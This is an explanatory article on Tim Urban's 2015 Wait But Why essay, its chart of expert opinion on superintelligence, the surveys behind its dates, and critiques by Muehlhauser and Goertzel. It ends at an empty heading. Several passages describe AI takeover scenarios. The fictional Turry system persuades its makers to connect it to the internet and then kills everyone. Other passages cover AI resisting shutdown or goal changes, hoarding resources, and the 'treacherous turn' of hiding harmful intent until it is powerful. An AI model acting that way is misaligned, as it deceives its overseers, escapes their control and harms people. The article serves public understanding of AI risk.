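# Tim Urban's "Anxious Avenue" and "Confident Corner": a 2015 map of opinion about AI

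## The 2015 essay and its readers

Anxious Avenue and Confident Corner are two areas on a chart of opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) that the American blogger Tim Urban published in January 2015. The people Urban put on Confident Corner expect AI to become far more capable than any human fairly soon, and they are convinced it will turn out well. Those on Anxious Avenue think it could plausibly turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and they worry about which. The chart is in "Our Immortality or Extinction", the second part of Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015). Urban published the first part, "The Road to Superintelligence", on his site, Wait But Why, on 22 January and the second part later that month.

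Urban is a generalist who explains things for a living, and he came to AI as an outsider. He graduated from Harvard in 2004, ran education businesses with his friend Andrew Finn, and started Wait But Why with Finn in 2013. He writes the posts and illustrates them with stick figures. He told Dean Caravelis that he describes his work to strangers as writing long, thorough, illustrated articles on more or less anything that interests him. Before the 2015 essay he had one big success, a May 2014 post on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe.

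Urban wrote in a post on Elon Musk for Wait But Why (2015) that he picked AI because he knew it would matter hugely and he didn't understand it well enough. He started out sceptical, because films about evil robots struck him as unrealistic and he couldn't see why engineers wouldn't build in safeguards or simply cut the power. The blog was supposed to be weekly, but in Wait But Why's *Trying Something Different With the Schedule* (2015), Urban estimated that the two AI posts together took six weeks and more than 400 hours of work. That is a short time to learn a technical field, even if it is a lot for a blog post. He spent it mostly going through books, talks and surveys, and the chart is his own sorting of the dozens of opinions he found in them.

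### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Urban opens Part 1, which Gizmodo Australia republished with permission, by imagining a man from 1750 who visits 2015 and is so shocked that he might die. To shock someone else that much, the man would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, because a visitor from 1500 wouldn't be shocked enough. The hunter-gatherer would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban calls this interval a "Die Progress Unit" and argues that it keeps shrinking. He draws on what the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that more advanced societies progress faster because they are more advanced. On this view, anyone who forecasts the next thirty years from the last thirty will expect far too little change.

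*A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) gave the most detailed check on Urban's facts. Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, agreed with the posts in general. But he noted that the acceleration claim is heavily disputed. It may hold for information technology, but writers such as Tyler Cowen, Peter Thiel and Robert Gordon argue that innovation in general has slowed. He added that most of the essay doesn't depend on who is right. That seems correct, since the rest of the argument requires continued progress in AI, not in technologies such as cars or power stations.

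Urban then sorts AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) does one kind of task, such as playing chess, filtering spam or translating text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least as capable as a human across all intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in a definition Urban takes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In 2015 ANI was already common, but AGI and ASI did not exist.

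Urban's case that AGI might arrive soon starts with hardware. Kurzweil had estimated that the human brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, could perform about 34 quadrillion, but it cost $390 million. Urban therefore tracks how much computing $1,000 buys. He estimates that it bought a billionth of a brain's computing power in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, a trend that would reach a whole brain's worth in 2025. This thousandfold gain per decade requires computing power to double every year, but Moore's law, as Urban states it, has it doubling about every two years. At that slower pace, the gain over a decade is only 32-fold, and $1,000 in 2025 would buy about a thirtieth of a brain's computing power.

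Software is harder, and Urban admits that nobody knows how to make a computer generally intelligent. He describes three strategies: copy the brain, imitate evolution by breeding the programs that perform best, or build a computer whose main skills are doing AI research and rewriting its own code. He thinks the last may be the most promising. Muehlhauser objected to several details. Urban had written that scientists had just emulated the 302-neuron brain of a flatworm, and Muehlhauser replied that they hadn't. He added that AGI doesn't need to match the brain's raw computing power, since a better design could get by with less, just as a plane can fly without copying a bird.

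Urban argues that even an AGI with exactly human ability would have advantages over a person. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2015 microprocessor ran 10 million times faster, and people can upgrade an AGI's software and enlarge its memory. He also thinks people overestimate the range of human intelligence. On a scale that includes other animals, the least and the most intelligent person are very close together, so an improving AI would pass from one to the other very quickly.

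In Urban's account, recursive self-improvement could take a system from AGI to ASI in a short time. If programmers give an AI the goal of raising its own intelligence, each gain makes it better at producing the next, so the gains get larger and come sooner. This is called an intelligence explosion, a term Urban traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In Urban's most extreme illustration, a machine reaches the understanding of a four-year-old, produces a unified theory of physics within the hour, and is superintelligent 90 minutes later.

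Muehlhauser accepted the basic mechanism for the climb from AGI to ASI. But he rejected Urban's claim that most routes to AGI run through self-improvement, and expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI arrived. He also doubted Urban's figure of 90 minutes, because a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment run faster. He noted that only a minority of the people surveyed expected a very quick jump from AGI to ASI, as the second part of Urban's essay shows.

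The 90-minute story is the essay's most memorable image and probably its weakest claim. The chart in Part 2 requires only that superintelligence be possible and that such a machine have enormous power over people, which Urban infers from the way humans dominate every other species. If the climb took thirty years instead of an afternoon, superintelligence would arrive later and people would have more warning, but they would still have to ask how it will end.

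### The balance beam

Part 2 starts by explaining what superintelligence would mean, separating speed from quality. A machine might think like a person, only a million times faster, but Urban thinks the more important difference would be the kind of thought it is capable of. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster still wouldn't assemble an intricate model with custom tools. It can get used to seeing a skyscraper without ever understanding that humans built it. Urban thinks people would be just as limited compared with a machine only slightly above them. He concludes that there is "no way to know what ASI will do", and that anyone who pretends otherwise has misunderstood the idea. This fits awkwardly with the chart that soon follows, which shows what people think ASI will do, and it is a stronger objection to those who are sure of the answer than to those who are not.

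Urban draws on Bostrom to sort the possible outcomes. He describes every species as wobbling along a balance beam with extinction on one side, where 99.9% of all species so far have fallen. Bostrom calls extinction an attractor state, a condition that species tend to fall into and never leave. Bostrom thinks there is a second attractor state on the other side, which Urban calls species immortality, where a species would be permanently safe from extinction. Nothing on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to fall off on that side, but ASI would make it possible. Urban also thinks ASI's impact would be so great that it would probably knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other. He calls the moment this happens the tripwire.

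The beam is a vivid image, but it simplifies in two ways. It combines the survival of the species with the survival of its members, although humanity could last forever while each person still died. Urban means both, and the end of individual death excites him most. The beam also leaves little room for an outcome in between, such as superintelligence arriving and life going on much as before. But Urban writes only that a fall is likely, and he gives people who expect a neutral result their own place on the chart.

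After setting up the beam, Urban asks when humanity will hit the tripwire and which side it will land on. He writes that nobody knows either answer, though very clever people have worked on both questions for decades. He treats the first as a matter of forecasting. He restates the second as a question about power, asking who or what will control a superintelligence and what their motivation will be. He takes the questions one at a time, then combines the answers in a single chart, with the date as one dimension and the quality of the outcome as the other.

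### Who read it

Part 1 of the essay had 22,000 shares on social media by the day Part 2 came out. On 4 February, Jason Kottke's blog post *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) linked to both parts and quoted the passage on recursive self-improvement. The following month, a futurist's website ran *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015), which reproduced some of Urban's drawings of exponential progress.

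People who worked on AI risk also liked the essay, which is less common for a popular treatment of their subject. In May, Muehlhauser judged that the posts were "probably now among the most-read introductions to the topic" since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. He gave no figures, so this is the impression of someone who worked in the field. Rob Miles, commenting under Muehlhauser's reply, thought the essay got much closer to the truth than almost anything else for the same audience. In June the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published a recommendation by Melody Guan (2015). In *Wait But Why*, she called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson" and thorough enough for people who already knew something about the topic.

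The essay's exact readership is harder to establish. Y Combinator (2018), the start-up investor, said on its podcast that Urban's posts on AI, Musk and the Fermi paradox had been read millions of times, but did not give a figure for each topic. World Science Festival's *Tim Urban*, a speaker biography, lists over 600,000 subscribers and about a million monthly visitors for the blog, but it dates from after 2016, when the audience may well have been larger than when the AI posts appeared.

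The essay's length was an obstacle. On Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, Pawel Sysiak counted 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading, and offered an abridgement that tried to keep all the important ideas. He said the essay had completely changed his view of the future and he wanted more people to get through it. Wait But Why also has a Chinese version, though that alone doesn't show how many people read the AI essay in Chinese.

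Musk read Urban's blog, and he telephoned Urban in the spring of 2015, within months of the AI posts. Urban describes a conversation about Tesla, SpaceX and the car, space and solar industries, which Musk wanted help explaining to the public. The call led to a four-part series on Musk's companies. It shows that Musk valued Urban as an explainer, but his part in the story is easy to overstate because the call doesn't show what he thought of the AI posts.

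Urban reused many of the essay's ideas in a later talk at the Wharton School, which Knowledge at Wharton wrote up. These included the visitor from 1750 (George Washington in the talk), the chimpanzee and the skyscraper, and the three levels of AI. In 2025, *The Path to Superintelligent AI* still used Urban's three levels to introduce readers to the subject.

The two place names did not spread in the same way. The clearest use of "Anxious Avenue" by anyone other than Urban is in Muehlhauser's reply, which quotes a sentence of Urban's to disagree with it. No comparable use of "Confident Corner" has turned up. Even the write-up of the Wharton talk puts many experts in an "anxious" category without using the full name. Readers passed on the ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence and the story of a machine that improves itself, both of which can be explained in a paragraph of plain text. The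 place names are labels on a drawing, and they mean little to someone who hasn't seen where they sit on it.

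## How the chart combines timing and outcome

The chart is a square in which horizontal position shows the expected outcome of superintelligence, from bad on the left to good on the right, and vertical position shows when it is expected to arrive. On Wait But Why, Urban describes someone standing where the square's two dotted lines cross as "totally uncertain". He needs two dimensions because people can agree on the date but disagree about whether the outcome will be good. Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, both expected superintelligence within a few decades. Kurzweil looked forward to it, while Joy warned of the dangers in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

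Most of the opinions Urban read fell in what he calls the Main Camp, which includes both Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. Panicked Prairie and Hopeless Hills lie on the far left, where people expect disaster. The first name suggests fear and the second resignation. People who expect a roughly neutral result have their own camp. Urban also names an "I Like to Think About Other Things Camp" for people who have never taken the subject seriously enough to have a view. He once belonged to it. He thinks people don't take AI seriously because of unrealistic films, the difficulty of believing in something that doesn't exist yet, and the habit of worrying about today's problems. He wants readers to move to one of the experts' camps, and he would count even a position where the chart's dotted lines cross as progress.

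### Soon, much later, unsure or never

Urban sorts opinion on timing into four groups. Kurzweil, Joy, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expect superintelligence within the next few decades. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor think this badly underestimates the difficulty and that superintelligence is much further off. Bostrom thinks neither group has grounds for confidence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thinks superintelligence will probably never arrive.

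Those who say "soon" rely on exponential growth. They compare the doubters to someone who saw how small the internet was in 1985 and concluded that nothing would come of it. The doubters reply that each step towards intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, which could cancel out the exponential improvement in the tools. Both could be true, so the disagreement is about whether the difficulty grows faster than the tools improve, and Urban offers no measurement of either.

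Bostrom and Dreyfus are hard to place on an axis of dates. Urban reports that Bostrom would accept any date for superintelligence from ten years away to the end of the century, which covers a long stretch of the axis. Dreyfus expects superintelligence never to arrive, so he has no date, and any view he has of how it would turn out can only be hypothetical.

Kurzweil is the easiest to place. He expects AGI by 2029. By 2045, he expects ASI to have remade the world, which he calls the singularity. According to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a September 2026 Hungarian news report from itmania.hu, he still stands by these forecasts.

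Urban mentions in a footnote that Kapor has bet Kurzweil $20,000 that AGI won't exist by 2030. The actual bet is narrower. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test before the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. Here, three judges each spend two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human. Kurzweil treats a pass as proof of human-level intelligence, which explains Urban's wording. But a machine could in principle pass and still fall short of people at many other intellectual tasks.

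The bet is still open. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but not under the bet's rules. Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, whether a computer would pass the bet's test in time, and forecasters there have put the chance at 85%.

### Where 2060 comes from

Urban puts the centre of expert opinion on ASI at 2060, a date he works out from a survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about 550 people were invited in 2012 and 2013 and 170 replied. Urban describes those invited as AI experts at a series of conferences, but that fits only two of the four groups. One group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and most of its members did no technical work. Another had attended two meetings in Oxford on AGI and its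 risks. The remaining invitations went to a Greek association of published AI researchers and to the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the term AGI because they didn't want respondents to link the survey with a particular school of thought. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They then estimated the chance that a machine far better than every human at most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty. Urban treats these two machines as AGI and ASI, which is a fair approximation, although his own definition of AGI covers all intellectual tasks, not just most jobs.

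The table shows each group's median answers. The last column applies Urban's method to each group, taking its 50% date for AGI and adding an estimate of how long ASI would take to follow.

| Group | Replies | AGI: 10% / 50% / 90% chance by | ASI within 2 / 30 years of AGI | Resulting date for ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% / 60% | 2072 |
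| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% / 90% | 2055 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% / 55% | 2077 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% / 50% | 2080 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% / 75% | 2059 |

Urban uses the combined figures in the bottom row. The survey didn't ask how many years after AGI the chance of ASI would reach 50%, so he guesses 20 years, based on the 10% chance within two years and the 75% chance within thirty. Adding 20 years to 2040 gives 2060. His guess is a good one, because if the probability rises in a straight line between the two answers, it reaches 50% after about 19 years.

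Adding the two numbers is less safe, because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total. In an invented example, AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2060, and ASI is equally likely to take another 10, 20 or 40 years regardless of when AGI arrives. The medians, 2040 and 20 years, add up to 2060, but only four of the nine possible combinations give 2060 or earlier, and the median date for ASI is 2070. The survey's answers are lopsided in the same way, with the 90% date for AGI 35 years after the 50% date and the 10% date only 18 years before it. With figures like these, adding the medians tends to give too early a date.

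The mix of respondents probably matters more. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from attendees of AGI conferences, which are meant for people who think general intelligence is a practical research goal. They are the only group whose answers put ASI before 2060. Urban cites a second survey in support, by the author James Barrat, in which 42% of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and another 25% by 2050. But Barrat polled people at Goertzel's annual AGI conference, so his survey drew on the same community and provides little independent support.

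Muehlhauser preferred the most-cited authors' median of 2050 for AGI, though he didn't think it was very different from 2040. The gap is wider for ASI. These authors gave a 50% chance of ASI within 30 years of AGI, so adding 30 to 2050 gives 2080 without any guesswork. That is 65 years from 2015 instead of 45. The later date also makes Kurzweil more of an outlier. Urban wrote that Kurzweil's dates were not much more ambitious than the median, but 2045 is 15 years earlier than 2060 and 35 years earlier than 2080. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, though, so 2080 is a rough figure too.

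AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, an online summary of the survey, lists the most-cited authors' dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which would remove the difference in AGI dates. The published paper lists 2024, 2050 and 2070. The row in the summary is almost certainly a copying error, because its dates are exactly the combined figures for all four groups.

The survey also represents skeptics like Dreyfus poorly. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom followed up with a sample of those who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that the majority who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle that. Respondents could also tick "never", and 16.5% did so when asked for the year by which AGI would be 90% likely. The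 medians exclude those answers, so 2075 is the median only among people who thought AGI would ever become that likely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, the same year the most-cited authors gave in 2013. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, was 2047. But AGI here is a far harder milestone than the 2013 one, which was doing most jobs as well as a typical person. A commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel has to agree that such a system exists. The matching year therefore doesn't mean that expectations have stayed the same, and the same experts would presumably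 give an earlier date for the easier milestone.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 moves the date for a 50% chance to the late 2050s. But the panel may be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, which runs this benchmark, credited a model with just over three hours before the survey closed.

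### Showing an outcome as a single position

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. On average, respondents gave 24% to extremely good, 28% to good on balance, 17% to more or less neutral, 13% to bad on balance and 18% to extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. Urban combines these into 52% good and 31% bad, and concludes that the experts are pretty sure AI will be a huge deal.

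The figures don't quite support this. The two extreme outcomes together received 42%, and the three milder ones received 58%. Among the most-cited authors, the extremes received only 28%. Urban notes that the question concerned AGI and guesses that the neutral share would be lower for ASI, which seems plausible.

An average also doesn't show how opinions are divided. The 52% could come from 170 people who were each unsure, or from a large group of convinced optimists and a smaller group of convinced pessimists. The same problem arises when Urban has to choose one position between left and right for a single person.

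Suppose paradise scores +1, extinction −1 and a neutral result 0. Someone who gives even odds to paradise and extinction has an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Someone who is certain that nothing much will change also has an average of 0. If the chart plotted averages, both would stand on the same spot, although the first thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. They differ in the spread of their expectations. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. A single horizontal position can't show both the average and the spread.

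Urban addressed this problem on Wait But Why by giving the neutrals their own camp and defining the middle of the chart as the place for people who find both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome plausible but don't know which it will be. This separates the two views, but it changes what the horizontal axis measures. Further right now means more confident of the good extreme, roughly as if the axis showed the probability of paradise if the result is extreme. A neutral result has no natural place on that scale.

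On this reading, the people in the middle should put the odds near even, but many of those Urban had in mind did not. Muehlhauser wrote that many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He also knew a researcher who thought a really good outcome was about 65% likely but considered a 35% chance of extinction well worth the work of hundreds of scientists. Urban's phrase about not being sure yet fits all of them, since even 85% isn't certainty. A strict plot of their probabilities would put some well left of centre and others to the right.

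The middle of the chart, where the dotted lines cross, also combines two kinds of uncertainty. It includes both a reader who has just started to think about AI and a specialist who has studied it for years and concluded that it could go either way. One good argument might move the newcomer a long way across the chart, but the specialist has probably heard it already.

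## What Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue mean

More than three quarters of the experts Urban read fell into two parts of the Main Camp, Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. On Wait But Why, he describes the people on Confident Corner, who are sure of a good outcome, as "buzzing with excitement". People on Anxious Avenue are excited too, but the chance of disaster makes them tense. Urban compares their view of humanity to the opening of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They think humanity is behaving like the man who makes off with a golden idol, thinks he has won, and dies in a trap, rather than like Indiana Jones, who understands the traps and gets out.

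The two camps largely agree about how good a good outcome would be, but in Urban's account only Confident Corner is confident that it will happen. As evidence of this agreement, he cites Bostrom, who warns about AI as prominently as anyone and is, in Urban's words, "very much not on Confident Corner". Yet Bostrom finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or at least help to solve, and his examples include disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also thinks a superintelligence could stop and reverse ageing, or let people upload their minds to computers. Urban had expected Kurzweil's critics to call such things impossible, but many told him in effect that they were possible if humanity reached ASI safely, and that getting there safely was the hard part.

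People can share a hope and still disagree about what to do. Let p be the chance of a good outcome, G its value and L the loss from a catastrophe. The expected value of building superintelligence is then pG − (1 − p)L. Kurzweil and Bostrom roughly agree on G but not on p. Raising p by one percentage point adds (G + L)/100 to the expected value, so the more someone values the good outcome, the more effort is justified in making it likelier. High hopes are therefore a reason for caution, unless p is already close to 1.

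But the agreement about G is narrower than Urban suggests, because he found it among people who already took superintelligence seriously. Muehlhauser pointed out that Bostrom and Kurzweil are both famous futurists. He shared their view of what a superintelligence could do for people, but he thought most AI scientists would say that Kurzweil's predictions obviously can't come true.

### The case for confidence

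Urban uses Kurzweil as his guide to Confident Corner. Kurzweil expects biotechnology, AI and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to combine to transform human life. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would repair worn-out cells, machines would replace organs, and people would eventually become entirely artificial. To defend the idea that ageing is curable, Urban compares the body to a car, which would run forever if someone perfectly replaced each part as it wore out. He argues that the body, though far more complex, is also a physical object.

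That argument is about what a superintelligence could do, not whether it would do any of this for people, so the confidence needs separate support. Some of that support comes from Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster, which Urban calls pretty good. Muehlhauser noted that the usual figure, 86% of predictions correct, is Kurzweil's own assessment, and that independent graders scored him much lower. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was impressive, and gave Kurzweil credit for making so many specific predictions.

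Believers argue from history that technology has helped people far more than it has hurt them, so it is naive to expect disaster from the next invention. Urban later gives a reply to this, though he doesn't present it as one. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing marbles from an urn. Most are white, meaning neutral or helpful, some are red, meaning harmful, and a very few may be black, meaning fatal to the species. Urban remarks that readers know humanity hasn't drawn a black one yet because they are alive. Anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, however many black marbles are in the urn. So while the record is good evidence that most technologies help, it is much weaker evidence that none could kill everyone.

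Kurzweil's next premise is that superintelligence will emerge from many separate efforts and be deeply integrated into civilisation's infrastructure. If so, no single company's mistake would decide everything. Bostrom, however, thinks the step from AGI to ASI will probably take days or less, in which case a project only a few days ahead could permanently suppress its rivals. He calls a single system with that much control a singleton. Much of the disagreement between the camps is therefore about speed, because many efforts can balance one another only if they reach superintelligence at about the same time.

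Finally, Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. He says it will be in human bodies and brains, and so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". This also depends on speed, because the merger has to keep up with the machines. Kurzweil's dates leave 16 years between AGI and the singularity, but if AI went from AGI to superintelligence in a few days, no one would have time to merge with it. People also disagree about values, and some people are malicious, so a superintelligence that was literally us would inherit both problems.

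The most prominent criticism Urban heard of people on Confident Corner was that they may be dangerously wrong about the downside. He notes that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gives only about 20 of its more than 700 pages to potential dangers. A short answer can still be correct, but the weakness of Kurzweil's is that it relies heavily on humans merging with AI, which may not happen in time.

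Ben Goertzel, whom Urban also puts on Confident Corner, gave the dangers much more space. In *Superintelligence*, a long response to Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) agreed that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improvement is a likely route to it, that its behaviour would be hard to predict, and that it would probably drift away from the goals people gave it. But he disagreed that this would quite likely end the human race.

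Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom shows terrible outcomes to be possible and then writes as if they were likely. Bostrom has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", whose answer Goertzel summarises as "maybe", but no matching chapter on utopia. Goertzel thinks the odds of AGI killing everyone are not that high. He gives no number and says nobody has a rational basis for one.

This is a good reply to anyone nearly certain of doom, but it gives less support to Confident Corner, because if nobody can estimate the odds, nobody can know that they are low. Goertzel, who calls himself "a tremendous AGI optimist", admits that the uncertainty sometimes disturbs him.

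Goertzel also argues that delaying AGI is dangerous. As biotechnology and nanotechnology improve, fewer people with less expertise can do more damage, and he thinks AGI has a good chance of protecting humanity from them. He proposes an "AGI Nanny" that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI arrived gradually. The danger of delay seems to be the optimists' best argument, because it means there is a risk of catastrophe whether people build AGI or wait. But the nanny would need enough power to police the world and values good enough to be trusted with that power, and the two camps disagree about whether people can build such a system.

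### The case for anxiety

Urban writes that the people warning about AI worry about a system that very competently pursues a goal nobody thought through. None of them, he says, expect a machine to become evil, as in films. Most don't think a malicious government or terrorist group is the most likely cause of extinction either, because bad people would have as much trouble controlling a superintelligence as good people.

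His example is Turry, a fictional machine that a small start-up builds to produce handwritten advertising notes. It is programmed to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. It becomes superintelligent without its makers noticing, persuades them to connect it to the internet for an hour, and kills everyone a month later. It then turns the Earth, and eventually other planets, into notes.

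The story depends on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Turry gets much smarter, but its goal is still handwriting. Urban suggests that a superintelligent spider would likewise still be a spider. He thinks people expect a machine's goals to change as it gets smarter because they imagine a clever machine as a clever human.

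Goertzel objected that the thesis holds only "in principle". He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He argued that the AI people build won't be a random pick from all possible minds, because people will design it, teach it and live with it. He found it very unlikely that a massively superhuman mind would devote itself to something as stupid as paperclips, the standard example in the field. He is right that the thesis gives no probability. It only removes the assumption that intelligence brings good values with it, and leaves open whether training and teaching would bring them.

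Urban next argues that very different goals give a system some of the same reasons to act. Turry can't write notes if people switch it off or change its goal, and it can write more notes with more energy and matter, including the matter in human bodies. A machine told to calculate the digits of pi could similarly turn the planet into computer storage. Neither machine would need to hate anyone to do this, and Urban compares their indifference to that of people who get a haircut without considering the hair.

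Goertzel suspected that this view comes from projecting human drives onto machines, much as a dog might assume that superintelligent dogs would care mostly about meat and running around. He also argued that self-preservation could be a handicap, because a system that would replace itself with something completely different has more freedom to design a powerful successor than one with a fixed goal of continuing to exist. This is a real problem for the claim about survival, but less so for the claim about resources, since the successor would presumably need energy and matter too. Goertzel, however, expected advanced technology to make these abundant enough to change such systems' goals.

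Muehlhauser also corrected Urban's claim that AI systems pursue whatever goals their creators give them. Most AI programs in 2015 had no overall goal. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, Apple's assistant Siri followed a long list of rules for responding to different requests, and only some of its components were even roughly goal-directed. He expected this to change as systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. A Predator drone, for example, works out its own route to the destination its operator gives it. So the AI of 2015 was poor evidence for Urban's claim, but the argument about later systems still holds.

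Someone has to choose a powerful AI system's goals, and human values are hard to write down. Urban describes some attempts, several of them from Bostrom. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, and one told to end hunger might kill everyone who could be hungry. A fixed moral code would avoid such results but bind people forever to the morals of one period, as if everyone today had to live by medieval ones. The best proposal Urban found came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the institute that became MIRI. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. Urban isn't happy about staking humanity's future on a computer's interpretation of those wishes, but he thinks enough careful work might produce a safe design.

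Goertzel thought these failures were mostly a problem for AI built to maximise an explicit measure of success. A system that absorbed human values through long contact with people might avoid them, though he conceded that it could also learn the wrong lessons. Muehlhauser was more pessimistic than Urban here. He suspected that changing an AI's goals later wouldn't be enough to make most early designs safe. He compared this to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable, when the only realistic hope is a system designed for security from the start. He later added that researchers disagree a lot about how hard the problem is.

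Muehlhauser's other correction concerns the word "Friendly", which in this field describes an AI's effect on humanity, not its manners. Urban wrote that Turry started out Friendly and turned Unfriendly. Muehlhauser explained that this can't happen in the usual sense of the term, because an AI that becomes harmful once it is powerful was Unfriendly all along. Urban more or less fixes this himself when he later writes that Turry never switched. The distinction matters for testing, because good behaviour from a weak system proves little about whether it would stay harmless at any level of power. Bostrom calls a sudden change from good to harmful behaviour as an AI becomes powerful a "treacherous turn". Goertzel saw no reason to think it especially likely, and suggested experiments on less capable systems to find out when it occurs.

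The last premise is that developers are racing. Companies, governments and armies all want to be first, and Urban expects them to get a system working with some simple goal and leave safety for later. He adds that there is far more money in building AI than in making it safe. Muehlhauser thought Urban overstated how far the race had got. Urban had said many groups were trying to build AI that improves itself, but in 2015 almost nobody was working directly on the kind of self-improvement that could cause an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser also doubted that a project would stay secret, because a list of 500 researchers would probably include the 150 most talented in the world, and others would notice if they disappeared. He wasn't sure that watching for disappearances would still work in 30 to 60 years.

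Urban concludes that almost any AI will be Unfriendly unless its makers plan very carefully. That conclusion alone would put people well to the left of the chart's centre, but they stay on Anxious Avenue because they hope the planning will happen. Bostrom offers some grounds for that hope, since people get to make the first move. The uncertainty on Anxious Avenue is therefore largely about what people will do before superintelligence arrives.

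### Whom Urban placed

Urban names only a few of the people behind his "three quarters", and he says much more about some than others.

| Person | Camp | Evidence in Urban's text |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Confident Corner | A long account of his predictions and his reasons for confidence |
| Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize | Confident Corner | A passing mention as someone who shares many of Kurzweil's predictions |
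| Ben Goertzel, AGI researcher | Confident Corner | The same passing mention |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | Anxious Avenue | Urban calls him "a resident of Anxious Avenue" |
| Stephen Hawking, physicist | Anxious Avenue | A warning that ASI could end the human race |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Anxious Avenue | A remark that he doesn't understand why some people aren't concerned |
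| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | Anxious Avenue | A fear that humanity is "summoning the demon" |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Anxious Avenue, by implication | Not on Confident Corner, and afraid of the kind of disaster in the Turry story |

Urban gives little evidence that Hawking, Gates and Musk belong on Anxious Avenue. He briefly quotes each of them expressing worry, but people on Anxious Avenue also find an extremely good outcome plausible. Urban says that everyone there is partly excited, but he doesn't show this for these three. The evidence for Bostrom is much stronger because Urban quotes him at length on both the hopes and the dangers, though Urban never directly calls him a resident.

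Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, appears in the text only as the man who asked Kurzweil to become a director of engineering there in 2012. Urban's prose doesn't put Page in either camp, and hiring an optimist doesn't show that Page was one himself.

### Where Urban stood

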